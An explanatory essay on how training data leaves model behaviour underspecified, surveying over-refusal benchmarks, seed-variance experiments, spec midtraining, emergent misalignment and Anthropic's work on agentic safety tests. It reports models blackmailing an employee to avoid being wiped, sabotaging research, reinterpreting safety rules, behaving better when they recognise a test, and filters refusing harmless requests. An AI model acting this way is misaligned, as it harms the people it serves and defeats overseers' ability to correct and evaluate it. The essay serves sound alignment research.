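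*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six recent models came close to the best possible scores on the older tests of over-refusal. On one of these tests, XSTest, a filter described in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) wrongly flagged 4.8 percent of the safe prompts, or about 12 of 250. Its developers had trained it on WildGuardMix, so that dataset's one-sided labels for refusals did not make the filter especially prone to flagging prompts that contain dangerous-sounding words.

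Refusal rates for harmless requests vary widely on other tests. In Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08 percent of harmless requests. The later Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23 percent, mainly requests about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*. On appliedscientific's *refusalbench*, a public leaderboard, Opus 4.5 refused 33 percent of the prompts classed as benign. The two tests must differ greatly in their prompts or in what they count as a refusal, and neither number is a general rate. Anyone who writes a test for over-refusal also has to think of the harmless requests that a model might mistake for harmful ones.

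In the newest systems, separate filters cause many of the unwanted refusals. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 itself rarely over-refuses, but that the filters around the public version, Claude Fable 5.1, still block some harmless uses. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how filters affected outside tests of the earlier Claude Fable 5. In one collection of benchmarks, an older model answered about 8 percent of the tasks, mostly science questions, in Fable 5's place. Another tester recorded refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions.

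A high rate of this kind can come from a cautious threshold rather than a shortcut in the training data. Anthropic says it chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's greater ability in cybersecurity. If a filter estimates risk accurately and blocks every request with at least a 5 percent chance of being malicious, then among requests right at the threshold it blocks 19 harmless ones for every malicious one. More training examples would help only if they let the filter distinguish the malicious request from the harmless ones.

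## Models trained on the same data or rules that behave differently

An audit can show that two rules fit the same examples, but not which rule a model will learn or whether another model would learn the same one. To find out, researchers train several models on identical examples while varying another part of training, such as the order of the examples, and then compare how the models behave on familiar and off-distribution inputs.

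Suppose the shop trains its refund bot 100 times on the same 200 dialogues, in a different order each time, and all 100 bots pass a test made of similar dialogues. If 60 of them then refund a polite customer without a receipt and 40 refuse, the shop's policy depends on chance differences between training runs. If all 100 refuse, the reason may be a shared inductive bias, so the spread across runs can understate how much the examples leave open. The counting argument, with its 2⁹⁶⁴ policies, overstates it by including policies that training would never produce.

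### One hundred runs of one model

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the MNLI inference dataset. Every run started from the same pretrained model and used the same examples. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting values of the final layer, which turns BERT's output into a label.

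On ordinary MNLI examples, the 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and any two models gave the same label 93.1 percent of the time on average. The researchers then tested them on HANS, where the word-overlap shortcut fails. In one kind of item, the model must judge whether "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". A model that relies on shared words wrongly answers yes. On these items, the worst model got none right and the best got 66 percent.

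The table shows accuracy on five kinds of HANS item in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise but doesn't follow from it. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Premise and false hypothesis | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object change places | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| The premise has an extra phrase, such as "behind the manager" | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| The premise has a relative clause, such as "who the tourists saw" | 9 | 67 | 33 |
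| The premise joins two nouns with "and" | 12 | 72 | 45 |
| The premise is passive | 0 | 4 | 1 |

All the means are below 50 percent, so the shortcut was common, but how much a model relied on it depended on chance differences between training runs.

Passive sentences are an exception, because the models mostly agreed on them. From "The senators were helped by the managers", nearly every model wrongly inferred that the senators helped the managers. Every model also scored at least 99 percent when the hypothesis did follow from a passive premise, so they seem to have answered yes to almost any passive item. Because the runs agree, comparing them doesn't show that the MNLI examples leave this case unconstrained, but the examples may still be compatible with the right answer. All the runs share a pretrained model and a network design, and either could have caused the mistake.

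McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different solutions fit MNLI about equally well, and that the starting weights and the order of the examples determine which one a training run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later evidence for this from Juneja and colleagues. They found that gradually changing the weights of one successful model into those of another keeps the fit to the data good throughout. Between a successful model and an unsuccessful one, the fit gets worse along the way, so the two kinds of model are separate solutions.

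Some differences between runs are only noise from a limited number of test questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports an experiment with 1,000 runs of BERT on a paraphrase task. Error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but with unlimited test questions it would have been an estimated 0.21. For a larger BERT, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation came from real differences between runs. Sampling noise of this size could easily explain the narrow range on MNLI, but not the 66-point range on HANS.

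### Repeated runs in vision and medicine

D'Amour and colleagues applied the same design to several other kinds of model in 2020. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes every random choice in a run. Accuracy averaged 75.9 percent on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7 percent on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A larger classifier, first trained on a far bigger image collection, reached 86.2 percent on ordinary photographs. The standard deviation across seeds was still about 0.1 points on those photographs and 1.9 points on low-contrast versions, so more pretraining had not removed the problem.

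A pair of the smaller classifiers disagreed on 16 percent of ordinary photographs and on 51 percent of those in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. This comparison exaggerates the effect because classifiers that make more mistakes have more ways to disagree. Accuracy varied only about twice as much on ObjectNet as on ordinary photographs of the same objects, although the variation on ObjectNet was larger than chance would produce.

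The experiment that most resembles a real product meeting a case missing from its training data tested ten models that detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The models differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning, and their training photographs came from four types of camera. Performance varied more between models on photographs from a fifth type, absent from training, than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images is unlikely to explain the difference (*p* = 0.007). Two of the models gave almost equally reliable risk estimates for each familiar camera, but the reliability of their estimates clearly differed for the new one. A hospital that bought the new type of camera could not tell from the standard test which of these models it had.

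The evidence from skin photographs is weaker. D'Amour and colleagues checked whether ten models for diagnosing skin conditions varied more within each of four skin types than in random groups of photographs of the same size. Only one skin type gave a result that looked systematic (*p* = 0.03). With four tests, at least one such result would occur by chance about 11 percent of the time.

Language models also vary with the seed used in pretraining. The researchers pretrained BERT on the same text with five different seeds, then fine-tuned each version 20 times to identify whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models had accuracies between 96.0 and 96.5 percent. They also measured how closely each model's associations between gender and occupation matched actual employment figures. These correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar values.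 The pretraining seed can thus affect how much a model relies on a stereotype after fine-tuning, even when test accuracy barely changes.

### Reward models that agree on the test

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used a similar grid for reward models. They pretrained a language model five times and fine-tuned each version five times on the same data, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on new pairs from the same source. At the largest size, about three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), they chose the preferred summary of a web post 71.4 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and were right 69.2 percent of the time on the helpful part of Anthropic's 2022 data, with a standard deviation of 0.6.

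The researchers then had each reward model pick the best of 16 responses. On both tasks and at every size, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different responses more than half the time. These disagreements may not be serious, because when several responses are about equally good, a tiny difference in score can change which one is picked.

A better test is how highly other reward models score the judge's pick. A judge with random errors tends to overrate its picks, because those errors partly determine them, so some drop is inevitable. But reward models from the same pretraining run as the judge scored its picks much higher than reward models from other runs did. Random errors in the judge's fine-tuning can't explain that gap. The reward models evidently got some of their preferences from their pretraining run rather than from the preference data. The gap persisted in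 larger models.

The reward models disagreed more after the researchers used one reward model to train a language model. This training shifts the language model's responses away from those in the preference data and toward whatever the reward model scores highly. Disagreement over how to rank the new responses grew especially when training only weakly limited this shift. So a developer who optimizes against a reward model makes off-distribution inputs more common.

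Eisenstein and colleagues combined five reward models, for example by averaging their scores or by subtracting a penalty when the scores differed. This helped, especially when the five came from different pretraining runs, but it didn't correct mistakes that all five shared. Language models trained for factual summaries still wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. Comparing repeated runs can't detect such errors either. But the errors resemble the common features of preferred responses that an audit of the data can find, so comparing runs and auditing the data complement each other.

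Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same preference data with the same settings. The models gave widely varying scores to the same correct answer to a question about who created Superman. The researchers attribute the variation to the modest size of preference datasets, usually hundreds of thousands of pairs, and the randomness of a short training run.

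This alone is weak evidence that the models would choose different answers, since adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt doesn't change how it ranks the responses. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed these shifts by adding a term to the training objective that keeps the average of the two scores in each pair close to zero. The constant also doesn't affect differences in which of 16 responses each model scores highest.

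Banerjee and colleagues propose changing a language model less where reward models disagree more. In a simulated choice among three responses, a learner that ignored this disagreement did worse than random choice 39 percent of the time, compared with 0.15 percent for one that took it into account. The simulation favors their method, because the worst response is also the one with the most uncertain score.

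### Two reasons for the same taste in cheese

The experiments above varied a random seed, which has no meaning, so they show that behavior is open but not how to steer it. In their 2026 experiment on model spec midtraining, Li and colleagues instead varied the documents used in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In this stage, the model was trained on many synthetic documents that discuss its spec, a written description of how it should behave.

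The fine-tuning examples were chats in which the assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone with these tastes might care about affordability, favor American products, or just like those cheeses. Li and colleagues wrote one spec that explains the preferences by affordability and another by pro-American values. For each spec, they trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about it, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese chats.

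The copies generalized differently. The one trained on text about affordability preferred cheaper items in art, transportation and fashion, topics that did not appear in the chats. The other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The researchers repeated the training with four random seeds.

To check whether the documents alone accounted for the values, the researchers also trained models on the documents and general instructions without the cheese chats. These models showed the values less strongly in new areas, so the cheese chats contributed. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the same demonstrations can strengthen different values depending on the explanation a model has already learned. It doesn't show that the full training data left the values unconstrained, since the two copies were trained on different documents.

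The same team then ran a safety test that puts a model in charge of a company's email, where it discovers that it may be replaced and could prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking confidential data. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations with one question and one answer, so the test was very different from anything they covered. The spec explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. According to a forum discussion of the work by Li and colleagues, the researchers started these tests with models already trained to follow instructions.

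The table shows the percentage of the time that the models took harmful actions. The method in the last column outperformed the demonstrations in the middle column even without the written reasoning that those demonstrations include.

| Model | No added training | Demonstrations only | Documents and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68 | 48 | 5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 54 | 14 | 7 |

For Qwen2.5, the documents produced most of the improvement. For Qwen3, demonstrations with reasoning produced most of it on their own, and with up to 80,000 of them, models trained with or without the documents performed about equally well and took almost no harmful actions. The documents' main advantage may therefore be that models trained on them needed roughly 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations for a similar result. That could still be valuable if demonstrations of unusual situations are hard to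 think of.

### Bare rules, more rules and reasons

Suppose the refund shop's author notices that the dialogues leave some cases open. The author could add rules that explicitly cover gifts, damaged goods and lost receipts. Alternatively, the author could explain why the shop asks for receipts, which would make some interpretations of the existing rules less plausible without naming any new cases.

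Li and colleagues compared these approaches using three specs built on the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added detailed subrules, and the third added the reasons for each rule and was about as long as the second. They trained Qwen models on documents and demonstrations for each spec, using equal amounts of data.

Adding subrules and adding reasons both reduced harmful actions in the email tests. Reasons had a clearer advantage in reducing one fault, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this 20 percent of the time with the rules alone, 12 percent with subrules and 2 percent with reasons. For Qwen3, the figures were 6, 2 and 0 percent. An author who can't foresee every case may therefore gain more from explaining a rule than from adding subrules. But the result comes from one family of models and one kind of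 dangerous situation, and a different set of subrules might have done better.

Other work suggests that further training can erase the effect of such documents. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares training on synthetic documents that favor concern for animals with training on questions and answers of similar content. The documents had an advantage at first, but it disappeared after training on 5,000 samples of unrelated instructions. The initial advantage is also hard to interpret, because the document model was trained on about 5.12 million relevant tokens (words or pieces of words) and the other model on only about 0.19 million.

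OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports that the effects of training a model on texts about AI behavior mostly did not generalize beyond questions close to those texts. One copy of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini was trained on 230,000 texts in which AI systems behave well, a second on 230,000 in which they behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training. On multiple-choice questions close to the texts, they scored in the expected order. On tests of chat behavior, the first two copies mostly scored alike, and on one test the copy trained on bad behavior did better. On tests of models acting as agents, average scores did not differ significantly among the three.

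This doesn't contradict the results on model spec midtraining. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the texts, so its models were never trained on demonstrations of the intended behavior. Li and colleagues also found that documents alone worked far less well than documents followed by demonstrations. OpenAI also used different texts, which were fictional scenarios about AI systems rather than discussions of a spec. The safest reading is that documents can influence what a model learns from later demonstrations, but that descriptions of good behavior aren't enough to produce it.

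### Narrow training with broad effects

The cheese chats left open how far a preference would spread. In *emergent misalignment*, harmful behavior spreads well beyond the kind of task in the training examples. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers containing computer code with security flaws. The models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B.

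Such examples fit both "write insecure code" and "act against people's interests." A control experiment kept the code the same but changed the requests to present it as material for a course on security. Most of the broad misbehavior disappeared, so the code itself can't have been the whole cause. The educational setting made the second reading less plausible by giving an innocent reason for the flaws, much as the two cheese specs gave different reasons for the same taste.

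When the examples permit both a narrow and a broad lesson, repeated runs can split between them, as the BERT models did on HANS. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to produce such a split by changing the learning schedule. They found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. The model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning also predicted whether that question would later draw misaligned answers. Both results suggest that the model's prior favors the broad lesson so strongly that incidental details of training seldom matter.

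*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that exist before fine-tuning and correspond to a persona, or kind of character. Narrow fine-tuning led to misaligned answers 27.7 percent of the time. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced that figure to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made the broad misalignment worse. Models seem to generalize more broadly from varied training data, whether the data is good or bad.

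*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as contested and points to evidence that measured rates of misalignment shift substantially when different judges or thresholds are used to score the same answers. The usual measurements also don't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability, which can lead a model to give bad advice without any change in its values.

### Predicting how far a behavior spreads

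In November 2026, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues reported in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* that some of a model's behavior in cases its training examples don't cover is surprisingly regular. They fine-tuned five models of different sizes and designs on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then counted unsafe answers on other subjects, such as cooking and home repairs. They did the same for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), with training on legal or medical questions.

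Write *p*₁ for the rate of the behavior on the training subject and *p*₂ for the rate on another subject. The researchers converted each rate into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it. They found that

Φ⁻¹(*p*₂) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(*p*₁),

where Φ⁻¹ is this conversion and α and β are constants for a given pair of subjects. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 50 percent of the time would then give unsafe advice on home repairs about 31 percent of the time. If the medical rate rises to 84 percent, the rate for home repairs rises to about 54 percent.

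For 14 pairs of subjects, one line fitted all five models closely. The researchers also fitted each line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. In the median case, the predictions explained 94 percent of the variation in sycophancy and 67 percent of the variation in unsafe advice. OLMo 3 7B was an exception when trained on sports and tested on medicine. Its slope was 0.16, while the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

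Training for less time or with a lower learning rate reduced the spread of unsafe advice mostly because the model learned less of it. Training only the last three layers could teach the model the medical behavior well with less spread to other subjects. The slope relating unsafe medical advice to unsafe home-repair advice was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference, and the behavior was about as common on new subjects as on the training subject.

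These lines are less helpful for cases an author has overlooked. Fitting a line for home repairs requires testing other models on home repairs, so somebody must already have thought of the subject. The method also requires the trained model's rate on its own training subject, so it can make predictions only after training. And every example in these datasets shows the bad behavior, whereas ordinary gaps in coverage come from examples that are fine in themselves.

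In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried the harder task of predicting failures before training. Given a model, a dataset and a type of failure, such as deception, a forecaster estimates the probability that training will make the failure clearly more common. Their benchmark has more than 5,000 such questions. Leading language models did poorly when simply asked. On a test with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 percent of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0 percent. Models that forecast the effects of training on themselves did worse than chance.

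A more structured method did better. A language model inspected the dataset and rated how consistently its examples pushed toward the failure and how broadly they pushed toward bad behavior. A simple statistical formula combined these ratings with how common the failure had been in earlier training runs and how often the model already showed it. This method was right 69.7 percent of the time on stronger models and new datasets. Given one case where the failure emerged and one where it did not, it assigned the higher probability to the case with the failure about 80 percent of the time.

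Chen and colleagues also found that the choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of model or the type of failure. This also differs from the BERT experiment, where the outcome varied widely even though the dataset never changed. They measured failure by how often a model picked a bad answer to a multiple-choice question, which may not match its behavior in conversation. When they removed the examples their method flagged in a real collection of chats, models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

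### Twelve models and 300,000 conflicts

Written rules can leave cases open too. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such cases in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. They also wrote versions in which the user already leans toward one value. In one request, a user who is about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs.

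After removing near-copies, the researchers had over 300,000 requests, which they gave to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it), and then placed each model's answer on the scale. The disagreement score is

*D* = max(SD₁, SD₂),

where SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the twelve scores for the two values. The researchers counted a score of 1.5 or more as high disagreement. Six models at 2 and six at 5 would just reach this level. A single dissenter would have to be at the opposite end of the scale from the other eleven, since one model at 1 and eleven at 6 give only about 1.4.

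More than 220,000 requests produced a significant disagreement between at least two models, and over 70,000 produced wide divergence across most of them. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so these numbers don't indicate how often models disagree in ordinary use.

Besides their rules, the twelve models also differ in pretraining data, size and fine-tuning examples, and the four companies don't all want the same behavior. Claude models tended to favor ethical responsibility, Gemini emotional depth, and the OpenAI models and Grok efficiency. If two companies teach different priorities, their models will disagree even if each company's training determines what its model does in every case. Disagreement between such models is much weaker evidence that training left a case unconstrained than disagreement between two runs on identical data. Some of it may also be chance, since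 a model can answer the same request differently on another attempt.

Comparing models from the same company removes some of these differences. Zhang and colleagues tested five OpenAI models against the company's published spec, which all five share, though they differ in size and training. Three language models served as judges, with the majority verdict deciding. The table gives results for 1,000 randomly chosen requests and for 1,000 on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly.

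| Verdict on the five answers | Random requests (%) | High disagreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All five comply | 76.1 | 17.9 |
| At least one is noncompliant or ambiguous | 23.9 | 82.1 |
| All five are noncompliant or ambiguous | 1.1 | 5.1 |

In a finer comparison, all five answers failed on 0.7 percent of the requests with low disagreement and 9.7 percent of those with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues reason that if five very different answers all fail, the spec may contain principles that no answer can satisfy together. When they read such cases, they found contradictions and ambiguous wording in the spec. But requests on which the models disagree may also be harder, and hard requests would produce more failures even under a perfectly clear spec. The percentages are consistent with both explanations, so the individual cases are the more important evidence.

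On 17.9 percent of the high-disagreement requests, the judges found all five models' answers acceptable, even though the answers differed substantially. These cases are closer to the refund problem, because the spec ruled out none of the answers. Some of this freedom may be intentional, since a company may not care which of several reasonable answers a user gets.

Any two of the judges agreed on only about 70 percent of the verdicts, often because they interpreted the same principle in the spec differently. Developers also use language models to judge answers during training, so an ambiguous principle can lead to inconsistent labels in the training data.

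## A gap in Claude's safety training and its repair

Researchers who vary one part of training start from known examples and look for differences in behavior, but a developer that finds a fault in its own model has to work backward from the behavior to whatever the training left out. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues describe one such search at Anthropic in unusual detail.

The fault appeared in staged tests much like the company-email scenario in the work on model spec midtraining. In one version, the model's assigned goal is to serve American interests. It reads emails showing that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models that chose blackmail often wrote that it was ethically doubtful but that they had to stay in operation to pursue their goal. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96 percent of the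 time.

### Three explanations for the blackmail

The researchers considered three explanations. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behavior. Training in other skills might have had a harmful side effect. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that the model fell back on its pretraining prior.

The researchers think the gap was largely responsible. Chats without tools made up the vast majority of the Claude 4 models' safety data. That had been enough while people mostly used Claude for conversation, but in the tests the model could send emails and act on its own. In the shop, the equivalent would be a bot that had only practiced answering questions about refunds and then got control of the cash register. The researchers believe the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would.

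To check this, they changed the AI's name in a test that gives the model a chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often under randomly chosen names than as Claude, though it still misbehaved often as Claude. The effect of the safety training seems to depend partly on the character being named Claude. This counts against the first explanation, because if safety training had taught the harmful behavior, we would expect the trained character to show it most often. It is weaker evidence about the second, since a side effect of learning other skills could appear under any name.

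Another experiment changed the prior directly. A pretrained model wrote stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. The researchers trained a model on 14 million tokens of these stories, then on ordinary chats, and compared it with one trained only on the chats. The stories weren't about blackmail or the other temptations in the tests, but the model trained on them made harmful choices significantly less often.

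The researchers also ran a scaled-down version of Claude's post-pretraining stages on a smaller model, concentrating on the safety data. The rate of harmful choices fell slightly and leveled off early. If safety training had been causing the problem, the rate should have risen. But because the run concentrated on safety data, it can't show whether training in other skills caused the problem. The success of the stories doesn't rule that out either, because good examples could counteract a harmful side effect as well as fill a gap. A gap in the safety training is a plausible diagnosis, but the evidence against safety training as the cause is much stronger than the evidence against training in other skills.

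### Right choices with and without reasons

The obvious repair was to train on situations like those in the tests. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option after this and other kinds of added training, averaged over three tests: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training | Tokens (millions) | Harmful choices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
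| Situations like the tests, right choice | About 30 | 15 |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | About 30 | About 3 |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 | About 1 |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 | 1 or less |

For the second row, Claude wrote scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competitor. A language model judge then removed every response that took the unethical option, leaving about 10,000 examples. All of them showed the right choice in a situation much like the tests, but the rate fell by only seven points.

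Filtering the responses with Anthropic's reward model worked even worse. The researchers think the reward model, like Claude, was a poor judge of good behavior in these situations. If it had learned from the same kinds of chats, it would have had the same gap as Claude.

For the third row, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote its responses, then deleted those instructions before training. The most effective set told it to acknowledge uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. Two of the published responses show the change. In the one written without the instructions, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats weighs its goals and then briefly declines to sabotage a rival system. In the one written with them, an AI tempted to alter performance data explains that this would be falsification, calls the comparison with its rival unfair, and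 decides to object through proper channels.

The amount of data doesn't explain the improvement, because some comparisons gave similar results with exactly 8,000 examples each. A likelier reason is that an explanation makes some readings of an example, such as "concentrate on the urgent repair", less plausible, as with the specs that gave reasons. The models also write out their reasoning during the tests, so they may have learned to consider ethics before acting, which the bare choices gave them little practice in.

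### Advice instead of action

The most efficient dataset contained no temptations for the AI, only chats in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. One user, who protects a power grid from hackers, asks whether to let automated defenses cut off more of the network without human approval. An earlier automated response had left 47,000 customers without power. Claude declines to name a threshold, asks what went wrong the first time, and suggests automating only defensive steps that are easy to reverse.

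Three million tokens of such advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of examples close to the tests, roughly a 28-fold saving. The researchers produced the chats in six steps:

1. They divided Claude's constitution into sections that different prompts could address.
2. Claude generated scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem with moderately high stakes.
3. Claude drafted the prompt for each scenario.
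4. Claude reviewed the prompt and improved it.
5. Claude wrote a response under an extra instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Claude reread the whole exchange beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit it better.

Leaving out step 4 raised the rate of harmful choices to 2 percent, a change within the margin of error. Leaving out step 6 raised it to 19 percent, close to the 22 percent seen with no added training.

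This result is hard to explain by coverage alone. The dataset without step 6 had the same kinds of dilemma, and its responses followed an instruction to respect the constitution, but it hardly helped. Adding new kinds of case may therefore achieve little if the answers are mediocre, and very good answers can affect behavior in cases that look very different from the training examples.

The advice data were closer to the tests than they seem, though. The process began by giving a model a summary of the fault (Claude's willingness to take extreme action in its own interests) and asking which principles in the constitution were relevant. The experiment thus shows that training can carry over from advice to action when the authors know which fault they are correcting, but it is weaker evidence about faults nobody has noticed.

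Claude's writing habits also needed correction. The system prompts it wrote (standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation) too often began with "You are", and the users it invented introduced themselves by name and wrote long, orderly messages, which real users seldom do.

### Documents, stories and unused tools

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning, so they tried to teach the constitution more broadly. Claude wrote documents discussing the constitution in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. In one experiment, training on a mixture of more than 300 million tokens, including some stories, cut the blackmail rate from over 60 percent to 25 percent. A large set with more emphasis on stories cut it from 65 to 19 percent. These figures are higher than those in the table partly because they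 count only blackmail, and because the models had no other training aimed at the fault.

About 12,000 of the stories portray an AI with what the researchers call good mental health. It sets boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced harmful choices by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological content matters or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would work as well.

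The researchers also rewrote some documents as chats in which a user asks about Claude's values and Claude gives the same information. Models learned the facts better from the documents than from the chats. This may be because models get most of their knowledge from documents in pretraining, whereas chats can teach them that the assistant makes up answers about itself. The experimental models that recalled the constitution more accurately also resorted to blackmail less often.

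But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. The difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a later production model. Like the name test, it suggests that a model can learn how Claude should behave without fully treating that as a description of itself.

After the stages above, Claude goes through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. To test whether this would erase the gains, the researchers prepared four versions of a small model, three of them trained on documents about the constitution, and put all four through reinforcement learning on safety tasks. The versions that started out better behaved kept their lead. That is reassuring about safety tasks, but a full training run also includes a lot of coding and other work.

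Anthropic's safety tasks covered many topics, but in most of them a user made a harmful request in a plain chat. In the simplest repair, the researchers kept the users' requests but added descriptions of tools, which the model never needed, and made the system prompts longer and more varied. Models trained on a mixture that included the altered tasks improved faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests, by a small but significant margin. The original chats fit both "behave safely" and "behave safely when there are no tools", but the altered chats fit the second rule less well. Because the researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, the result doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

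### Passing the test without fixing the fault

Training on situations close to the tests eventually cut the rate of harmful choices to about 1 percent, but did not improve the models' results on a broader automated audit, which tests for many kinds of misbehavior in simulated situations. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice did best on that audit's overall measure of misaligned behavior.

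Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider it risky to train on examples close to the test. The developer can no longer rely on the test to detect the fault, and may not have reduced it. Only two production models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were trained on examples like these. Sonnet 4.5 almost never used blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations far from its training data. Those models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is less informative than the controlled experiments.

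Sonnet 4.5 had also become better at recognizing tests. The near-test examples fit "never blackmail anyone" and "never blackmail anyone in a test" equally well, but a model can follow the second rule only if it can tell tests from real use. Pan, citing Anthropic's report on the model, writes that Sonnet 4.5 mentioned much more often than Sonnet 4 that it was being evaluated, and that this seems to have made it look better behaved. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognizing tests. Misbehavior rose in some cases, but the model remained at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. Recognizing tests therefore explains some of its good scores, but not all of its improvement.

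Nobody has shown that the near-test examples caused this recognition, which a model might also learn from other artificial tasks. The evidence may become harder to collect. OpenAI warns that as training proceeds, a model's reasoning about oversight may stop appearing in what it writes.

### Whether to train on the decisions that matter most

The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues the opposite, that developers should train models directly on the decisions they worry about most. These include whether to help copy the model out of its developer's control, whether to adopt a new goal after hearing a strong argument for it, and whether to influence people for their own supposed good. Without such training, developers have to hope that good conduct in small tasks will extend to these decisions.

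The author compares this with teaching a network to recognize forks. A network trained on forks with three and five tines will probably recognize one with four but may fail on one with two or six. The remedy is to include the unusual forks and vary everything irrelevant, such as the lighting. For an AI's decisions, this would mean adding a small proportion of high-stakes cases in many different settings, which might not take many resources.

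In the comments, a reader objected that Anthropic had apparently tried this with Sonnet 4.5 and made the model better at recognizing evaluations. The author called this bad news for alignment and suggested that the examples had been too few and too similar in form. Another reader couldn't see how to identify which dimensions of variation matter. The number of tines is an obvious dimension, but nobody has a list of such dimensions for conversations.

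The author also worries more generally that if the rest of training rewards a model for seeking power, a few examples in which it says it is a harmless assistant amount to a lie about its goals. A model that reasons well might recognize the lie.

Anthropic's position allows some direct training. Kutasov and colleagues accept it for narrow problems, such as a known trick for getting around a model's safeguards, but object to it when a test represents a much broader fault. A developer could also train on some important decisions and test on others chosen by different people. The test would still measure generalization, provided that the two sets don't share the same writing habits.

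### What later models did

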